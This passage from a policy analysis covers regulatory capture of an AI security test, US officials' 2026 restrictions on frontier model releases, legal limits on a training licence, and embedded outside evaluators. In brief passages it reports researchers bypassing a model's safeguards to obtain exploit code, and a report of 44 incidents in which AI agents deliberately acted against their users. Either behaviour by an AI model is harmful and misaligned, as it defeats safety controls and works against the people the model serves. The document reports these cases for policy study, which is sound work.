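Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that keep newcomers out. Firms can also use their influence to weaken rules, which the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Companies could capture a security test in either way, and the signs of each would differ.

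| | Signs that the test is too strict for entrants | Signs that it is too lax for incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Only incumbents' buildings or suppliers can meet some controls, and those controls stop no attack in trials | The controls match what incumbents already do, and skilled testers get past them |
| Decisions | Rejected entrants resist test attacks as well as incumbents that passed | Testers break into incumbents soon after they pass |
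| Timing | Entrants wait longer than incumbents with similar applications | The regulator keeps extending incumbents' deadlines |

The regulator could set the standard at the protections incumbents already had. Incumbents would then pass without spending anything, entrants would have to pay for all of those protections, and the models would be no safer than before.

With so few developers, any evidence that the test favoured incumbents would be weak. Suppose testers attack certified incumbents 20 times and get in six times, then attack certified entrants 20 times and get in twice. This would suggest that entrants had to meet a higher standard. But if both groups were equally secure and eight of the 40 attacks succeeded, six or more of those eight would be against incumbents about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Outside experts could also re-mark a sample of applications with the names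 removed, but with only five incumbents they would often guess whose application they were reading.

### What experts told RAND

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study partly based at RAND, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how AI companies were trying to influence American policy. Kevin Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, a former one, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Wei showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Two colleagues independently sorted the answers into categories.

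| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through funding and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Choosing which facts officials get to see |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to engineers and chief executives |
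| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles, joint events and ties with journalists |

Most interviewees worried that the companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two were doubtful. One said that developers were not seeking barriers to entry because they had not yet built a successful business from their products. The other thought such barriers irrelevant when a training run costs billions of dollars. The first reason is weaker now, since Anthropic proposes a rule for developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue. The second applies only to the largest runs, and a low threshold would also cover far cheaper ones.

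The counts show how many interviewees thought a channel important after seeing it on a list, not how far any channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and no American rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force. Wei and colleagues also looked only for harmful influence. Most of their interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured, and the researchers warn against saying that it had. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed and describe the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

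### How capture could happen in a security test

Expertise is the hardest problem, because specialists disagree about the upper security levels, so a regulator has no settled outside opinion to check a developer's claims against. The former congressional staffer told Wei that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. A developer could tell an inspector that an expensive control was unnecessary on its chips, and the inspector might need months to check.

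Staff also move between government and industry. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. In France, Cédric O, a former senior official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. One interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when nearly all credible experts had ties to the industry. If a regulator had forty qualified inspectors and one developer hired five of them, the regulator would lose an eighth of its capacity, and the remaining inspectors would learn how much the developer pays. But banning such moves altogether would prevent regulators from hiring people who know where the weak points are because they have worked at a developer.

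If developers pay their assessors, the assessors depend on them for income. An assessor that charges each of five developers $5 million a year earns $25 million, and it could lose a fifth of that by failing one of them. A rule against paying more for a good result would not remove this pressure, because the developer can hire another assessor the next year.

Secrecy makes it harder to spot companies gaining control of the test. The regulator has to hide the details of its attack tests so that thieves can't use them, but the same secrecy can hide ineffective security measures or a waiver for a favoured company. Many of the people cleared to read the full standard would be current or former employees of the developers.

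A developer might also threaten to leave. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers proposals to supervise AI developers the way governments supervise banks. He points out that banks cannot escape their supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer could move abroad or publish its model. An incumbent with data centres and government contracts would find it expensive to leave, but its threat would worry officials much more than the same threat from the fifty-person company. This would push a regulator to be lenient with incumbents.

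### Altman's licence and its critics

OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. He also said that the rules should not slow down smaller companies or open-source projects. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the regulator. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to recommend people who could. The exchange was good-humoured, but Kennedy was turning to the industry to staff its own regulator. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, warned that rules might achieve little and still burden small companies so heavily that only big ones could comply.

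Critics soon called licensing a gift to incumbents, though their arguments differed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing would be neither feasible nor effective. They expected enforcement to become harder as training became cheaper. They also thought a more concentrated industry would leave many products dependent on the same few models and their flaws. This argument would hold even if every company asking for licences were sincere.

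Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, said that some large technology firms were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they could sell more. Andreessen compared the bootleggers to chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

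Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he had an interest too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of accusations of capture that suit the accuser, and cite Andreessen's as an example. An essay called *reverse regulatory capture* describes industry's tactic of complaining of capture in order to oppose regulation. Almost everyone who has the resources to join this argument stands to gain or lose from the outcome, so what each company asks for is better evidence than its motives.

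### What the companies asked for in 2026

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours binding rules, reported in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers had recently published a blueprint for federal legislation.

OpenAI published its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. The blueprint would require companies to protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders, and to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. Developers of the most capable models would also undergo regular technical assessments by organisations certified by CAISI. Security would be among the first subjects assessed. The blueprint sets no security level, and nobody would need permission to train. It says that the rules should reduce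 risk "without locking today's industry structure into law".

The licence Altman asked for in 2023 could have kept the fifty-person company out, but under the blueprint CAISI could only test the most capable models and recommend changes. The federal rules would also override state laws on the same risks. These terms would do little to exclude entrants, but they are what one would expect from a company that wanted a lenient regulator. They would also suit a company that honestly doubted a small agency could judge releases in time.

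Anthropic's framework also would not require permission to train, and it exempts small developers. Dario Amodei's September essay proposes letting the government block training. This is closer to the eligibility test than any other proposal from a leading developer, so entrants have the most reason to examine it.

ARI thinks the main danger is laxity. It objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks, and says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It wants government to set the standards, with advice from the developers.

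### California's auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Her law, AB 1405, sets up a register of auditors. From 2029, only those on it may check whether a company has the controls that state law requires of its AI systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous twelve months. That would stop an engineer from leaving a developer and immediately approving its defences, but it would not stop an auditor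 from taking a job at the developer afterwards.

The other law, SB 813, creates an optional higher status for auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The state must publish its criteria, and it can withdraw the status if an auditor has conflicts of interest or security failures of its own. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), auditors may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The working groups that advise on the standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The state should also consult start-ups, among others, "as appropriate", which gives them a weaker claim to be heard than the engineers.

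SB 813 expressly does not require an audit before a company develops or operates an AI system, so it cannot keep the fifty-person company out. It also sets no minimum protection for anyone's model weights.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of the January 2026 version of the bill, names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he proposed a similar system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). Under his proposal, government would authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers who chose to take part. In return, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

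An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version reduced this to a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, and the enacted law treats an audit only as relevant evidence. Legal protection would have favoured companies that could afford certification, so its removal is evidence against the idea that the industry simply bought the law it wanted. But the legislature also removed a more demanding provision, for audits against an "advanced safety standard", which was in a version the California Assembly analysed.

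### Whether support proves capture

If incumbents support a security test, critics will take this as proof that the test serves the incumbents. Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a higher standard for showing capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture should say what policy would serve the public, while admitting that others could challenge that view. They should then show that the actual policy moved away from that one and towards the industry's interest, that the industry intended this shift, and that it did something that could plausibly have caused it.

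The first requirement is hard to meet. Wei and colleagues collected 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. So someone who cares most about theft and someone who cares most about competition would disagree about whether the same strict test had been captured.

Altman's 2023 request fails the second requirement because Congress passed no licensing law, so it was at most a failed attempt. SB 813 would not be a case of exclusion, because it excludes nobody. A stronger criticism would be that the bill is too weak, but a critic would still have to show that the developers weakened it. OpenAI's blueprint shows what the company wants, but none of the blueprint's main federal proposals had become law by mid-November.

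A company's support for a security test is also weak evidence that it wants to exclude competitors. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30 per cent chance a company has that aim. A company with that aim would support the test 90 per cent of the time, and any other company 60 per cent of the time, since it might fear theft. Learning that the company supports the test then raises the chance that it wants to exclude competitors from 30 to only 39 per cent. The result will be similar whenever companies without that aim have good reasons to support the test.

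A company would be more clearly trying to control the test if it pressed for a security measure that only its own suppliers could provide, fought recognition of equivalent protections, or praised the test in public while lobbying against its enforcement in private. Such behaviour would be hard to defend. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

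Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which makes a rule worse than having none, from weak capture, which only reduces its benefit. A test that incumbents had shaped in their favour could still be worth keeping. If it cost buyers $2.7 billion a year by driving out a fifth firm but prevented $10 billion a year of harm from stolen models, repairing it would be better than scrapping it.

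### Safeguards

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding research and auditors independently of the industry, and giving outsiders better access to policymaking. They also recommend more transparency, stricter ethics rules for officials who leave for industry, and independent review. They call these suggestions preliminary. Technical expertise matters most for a security test, because a regulator that cannot judge a developer's claims gains little from the other measures.

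Publishing the criteria, but not the attack methods, would let entrants see what they have to achieve and let outsiders object to pointless requirements. SB 813 similarly lets auditors redact their annual reports for security reasons, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows and keep the full text for five years. Published criteria can still favour incumbents, and even good ones can turn into paperwork. Koonin warns that documentation duties may become "compliance theater".

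If assessments were paid for from a common fund, an assessor's income would not depend on its verdict. Every covered developer would pay in according to its revenue, and the regulator would choose the assessors. If fifteen assessments cost $10 million each and five incumbents had $40 billion each in revenue, a levy of 0.075 per cent would cover the total. Entrants without revenue would pay nothing, which would also lower the barrier to entry.

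There is good evidence for this approach from an unrelated industry. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their emissions. The experiment changed several things at once, so the central pool may not explain all of the improvement. Pollution is also easier to measure than security.

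Entrants could have seats on the committee that writes the test. Sending one engineer would take 2 per cent of the fifty-person company's staff but 0.1 per cent of a thousand-person company's, so the fund should pay entrants for their time. The committee would also need to limit each group's votes, since the steel companies showed how easily a determined industry can pack a meeting. Entrants may also want an easy test, or, once they have passed, a hard one for later entrants.

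Appeals protect a company that the regulator has wrongly rejected, whether because of a competitor's influence or a political grudge among officials. They don't correct wrongful passes, because a company that passed has no reason to appeal and the public does not see the file. An inspector general with cleared staff could fill this gap by retesting a random sample of the companies that passed and reporting the results to Congress.

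An expiry date would force lawmakers to review the test after, say, five years. It should apply only to the detailed standard, not to the duty to protect weights, or a deadlocked Congress could let all protection lapse. Incumbents would have an advantage at the renewal hearings, because companies that the test had shut out might no longer exist to object. The law could partly offset this by requiring the regulator to publish each year how many developers applied, how long they waited, how many passed and how large they were.

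## Licensing by official discretion in the United States in 2026

The safeguards in the previous section assume a regulator that follows written rules. In 2026, American officials decided when two developers could offer frontier models, and to whom, without published rules or a licensing law. Critics call this de facto licensing. It applied to finished models, not to training, but it is the best recent example of how the government behaves when it can refuse an AI company without explaining why.

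### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at hacking, and let only selected organisations use it. By 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let officials at CAISI examine their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

President Trump signed his order on AI security on 2 June. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials would help choose those partners. Semafor's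 *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that a previous version had allowed 90 days. The disclaimer of compulsory licensing mentioned earlier covers developing models as well as releasing them. The order gave nobody a right to sue over how officials carried it out.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. That covered foreign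 citizens on Anthropic's own staff in the United States.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. A law firm's account on Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

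Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders could check the claim by repeating the test.

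Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When a member asked whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that he neither confirmed nor denied that such a conversation took place. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and that a letter of this kind doesn't need the review by other departments that a licence application gets.

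On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about ways round its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

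### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch and quoted a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. It had not expected the government to approve each customer or to hold it to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

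The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but did not publish it. An official argued that the government need not share a document widely just because it is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

Outsiders know about the framework mainly from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either term. Open-weight models appeared to be left out. Some thought this would help companies trying to catch up, while others feared that customers would prefer closed models with the government's approval.

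On 9 September a coalition wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 29 September Trump and six developers signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls to track what their AI can do, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams that run the controls. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that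 the force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents. Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body would raise the same antitrust problems as any certificate that competitors write.

In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as coordinating investigations and lawsuits but having no role in approving models. By early December the companies had agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and the oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

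### Release and foreign access, judged on misuse

In June officials restricted who could use a finished model and when it could go on general sale. They based their decisions on how outsiders might misuse it, mainly for hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep training new models throughout. No public account mentions any inspection of how either company protected its model weights.

In June, the government's approval depended on whether a model reliably refused dangerous requests, not on how well its developer protected the weights. Even a developer with SL5 protection could have lost its customers overnight because someone found a prompt that bypassed the refusals. The 2026 decisions therefore provide no evidence on whether a security test would reduce theft, what it would cost or how many developers would pass.

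Three parts of the government's activity related to theft. The June letter cut off Anthropic's foreign employees based only on nationality, whereas an inspector checking which staff can reach the weights would look at vetting, permissions and access logs. Nolan reports that the framework requires models under review to be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited access for the developer's own staff. This protects a model for up to 30 days, but the model may already have spent months on the developer's ordinary machines. Review can also create a new target. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers.

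The third was a presidential memorandum of 5 June, which told defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres. It offered developers help but set no condition for training.

The episode is much more informative about official discretion, though it involved only two developers, one selling a product with a reported flaw and one that had not launched.

### Passing a test with unknown criteria

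Suppose the fifty-person company must spend $30 million on defences before it can apply for permission to train, and that permission would be worth $50 million to it. Applying makes sense only if its chance of passing is above 60 per cent. With a published list of required controls, it could hire a consultant to check its defences, learn that its chance was about 90 per cent, and expect to gain $15 million. Without a list, its investors might guess 50 per cent and expect to lose $5 million, so the company would not apply even though it would probably have passed.

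Incumbents suffer less from unpublished criteria because they can learn what officials want by talking to them. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Other companies would have to guess what officials want or hire someone who had been there.

A developer that does not know why it failed also cannot tell what to fix. Anthropic had to work out the government's objection partly from verbal evidence, and had the staff to spend two weeks on it. If officials halted the fifty-person company mid-run on similar terms, its 10,000 rented chips would cost $480,000 a day, or about $9 million over 19 days.

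Unwritten criteria also leave a developer unsure whether officials are punishing it for something else. Since February the Pentagon had been trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The company had refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes because it feared these would include fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. The courts were still considering the designation when the June letter arrived. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) asks whether officials would have issued the same order over a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable.

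The evidence for retaliation is thin. The Pentagon's technology chief said in May that Mythos was a separate issue from Anthropic's blacklisting, according to a CNBC headline that Sexton cites. Officials also held back GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI lost about 12 days of general sales of GPT-5.6, while Anthropic lost all sales of Fable 5 for 19 days and of Mythos 5 for two weeks. The reported flaw and the fact that Fable 5 was already on the market could easily explain the difference. Officials may have ignored the dispute completely, but they had no good way to prove it without criteria to point to.

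Suspicion can influence developers even if it is wrong. Anthropic chose to negotiate with the government instead of suing over the export controls. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next model has reason to keep quiet about a bad decision on its current one.

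### Legal limits on a training licence

The government would need legal authority to require a licence to train a frontier model, and Lutnick stretched its existing authority in his June letter. He relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world.

Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the main argument against this. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner technology or source code inside the United States can count as exporting it. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, and never sees the weights, the design or the code. The export-control bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count. Commerce could reply that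 foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay responds that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still exempt finished programs. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau has published three opinions saying remote use of software is not an export, and that a bill in Congress would give Commerce the power it claimed to have.

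Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

The argument would be weaker still for training. A company that trains a model in Ohio with American staff sends nothing abroad. Export law might reach a developer's security indirectly, because the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, called weights "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard essay says that giving someone the weights is probably a release. Commerce could perhaps require a licence before foreign employees handle weights and attach security conditions to it. Those conditions would cover few of the developer's defences, and they would not apply to a developer with no foreign staff.

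Congress could create a training licence by statute, which LawAI thought would be necessary, but the statute would need to be explicit. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency may decide questions of vast economic and political importance. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. A law that only required an agency to "ensure AI security" would invite a legal challenge the first time the agency stopped a training run.

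*Governing AI R&D*, the 2025 paper on approval laws, also predicts free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are a harder case because people don't read them. A security test also concerns measures such as locks and passwords more than a model's output. Under United States v. O'Brien (1968), the government may regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to expression if its interest is important and the burden on speech is no greater than necessary. A training licence would probably pass the O'Brien test if it depended only on security, but probably not if officials could consider the opinions likely to appear in the model's output.

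Official discretion makes the First Amendment problem worse. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), an appeals court panel struck down export licensing of encryption code, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt access to a court. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it is not binding, but a developer would surely cite it. Calling the process voluntary would not remove the risk. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court treated it as censorship when a Rhode Island commission advised distributors that certain books were objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution.

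The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how officials decide. In Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, even though the case concerned national security. But Ralls already owned the wind farms, whereas courts generally do not recognise a right to a licence that officials are free to refuse. A new applicant could therefore have less protection than a company whose existing licence the government wanted to withdraw. Binding criteria would help, because an applicant that met them could claim a right to the licence. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the law normally used to challenge agencies in court, which makes export law a poor basis for a fair test.

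### Published criteria and a route of appeal

Some secrecy is necessary, but it can be narrow. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) points out that export rules for encryption listed the key lengths they covered, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She wants the same for AI, so that developers can predict before training ends whether officials will review a model. For a security test, the regulator could publish the criteria, the computing threshold and the kinds of evidence it accepts.

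De Mooy would set a maximum review period and allow release if it expired. The same default would be dangerous for a training test, because an insecure developer could start its run if inspectors were too busy to finish their review. When the regulator missed its deadline, the developer could instead receive the provisional licence described earlier, capped at the level of open-weight models. The delay would then add little security risk, and the developer could at least begin work.

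She also wants officials to choose from a fixed list of outcomes and give written reasons, redacted only where national security requires it. Developers could appeal to a different authority. These rules should work better for a security test than they would have for Fable 5. A developer that failed because its staff lacked multifactor authentication could fix the problem and ask for a retest within days, while a finding of "an unacceptable risk of diversion" is much harder to act on. But at SL4 and SL5 the verdict depends more on expert judgement, so a rejected developer would need a second team of assessors and a lawyer with clearance to read the classified evidence.

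### Three proposals for reform

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He worries that one person could secretly use this power to help friends and hurt enemies. Dean Ball's 2025 proposal would move decisions from government to private certifiers. Sexton wants compulsory vetting before release by CAISI or government-licensed private auditors.

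| Proposal | Who decides | Which models | What a rejected developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conner | The executive branch, under a new statute | Any model it temporarily restricts, including open-weight ones | Go to court or ask Congress to override the decision |
| Ball | Competing private bodies that the government authorises | Those of developers that choose to take part | Try another body, or do without a certificate |
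| Sexton, first option | CAISI | All frontier models, before release | Wait for the decision to expire, since blocks would have time limits |
| Sexton, second option | Licensed private auditors | All frontier models, before release | The same |

Conner's proposal offers the best protection against abuse, because officials would have to disclose a restriction and defend it before a judge. But he leaves Congress to set the standard officials must apply, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. The court would be a much stronger check if the statute listed what a developer had to do.

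The question Sexton wants vetting to answer, "Is this model safe to release?", is hardly more precise than the undefined terms in the White House framework. He acknowledges drawbacks to both his options. CAISI could become a tool of the White House, and it might take years to assess models that developers replace within months. Private auditors would depend on developers for income and have more trouble getting classified information. He wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. At the $10 million per assessment assumed earlier, its present budget would pay for one and a half security assessments a year.

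Ball's certifiers would make a political grudge less damaging, since a developer rejected by one could apply to another. But a careless developer could look for the most lenient certifier or not take part. His scheme could serve as an eligibility test only if the certificate became compulsory. Conner and Sexton each propose government powers over the release of models, so a legislator who adopted either plan would still have to add an inspection of the developer's security before training began.

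## What outsiders can see when there are few developers

Opponents also argue that a security test would make it harder for the public to find out what AI developers are doing. Two separate changes could have this effect.

If a government cut the number of frontier developers from ten to three without changing their security, outsiders could test the remaining models as before but would have fewer to compare. Fewer rivals could check a developer's claims, and employees who spoke out would have fewer other developers to work for. If the government instead kept all ten developers and required SL4, there would be as many models and rivals as before, but fewer people could examine the weights, the code or the records of an accident.

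### What goes when the rivals go

Comparing developers shows whether a fault comes from one company's methods or from the technology. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, got unpublished information and access to internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, deliberately acted against their users' intentions. If only one company had taken part, the report could not have shown whether the others had the same problem.

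Rival developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic reported worrying behaviour in two OpenAI models, especially around misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. Neither company needed the other's weights, so strict protection of weights would not have prevented the tests.

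The table shows how these checks weaken as the number of developers falls, assuming for illustration that each rival has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a developer's false safety claim within a year.

| Frontier developers | Rivals that could check a claim or hire a critic | Chance that a rival exposes the claim | Does a published industry total hide each firm's figure? |
|---|---|---|---|
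| 1 | 0 | 0% | No |
| 2 | 1 | 30% | Not from the other firm |
| 3 | 2 | 51% | Mostly |
| 5 | 4 | 76% | Yes |

The last column matters because regulators often publish totals to protect trade secrets. If there are only two firms, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's, so a regulator might publish nothing. The third column probably makes having few firms look better than it is, because two firms can easily fall into a habit of leaving each other alone.

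### Watching a few sites closely

Supporters of restriction reply that inspectors could watch a few developers much more thoroughly than many. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes close supervision in which federal examiners would continuously check each covered developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Developers would also report to the government every quarter on how far AI had taken over their research.

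ARI's plan would cover only a handful of developers without requiring anyone to limit their number, because it applies to those that have begun a run of at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. The public would see much less than the examiners, because the quarterly reports would be confidential and the regulator would publish only an annual summary.

Having few developers also doesn't guarantee deep access. About five companies were at the frontier in 2026, and outsiders still saw only what each one agreed to show them.

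### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". The companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

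Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic had admitted six METR employees by 15 October. They have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

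Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, another evaluator, belongs to Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will assess how well OpenAI's models follow their developers' intentions and how well the company monitors them. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to saved models, source code,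 training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

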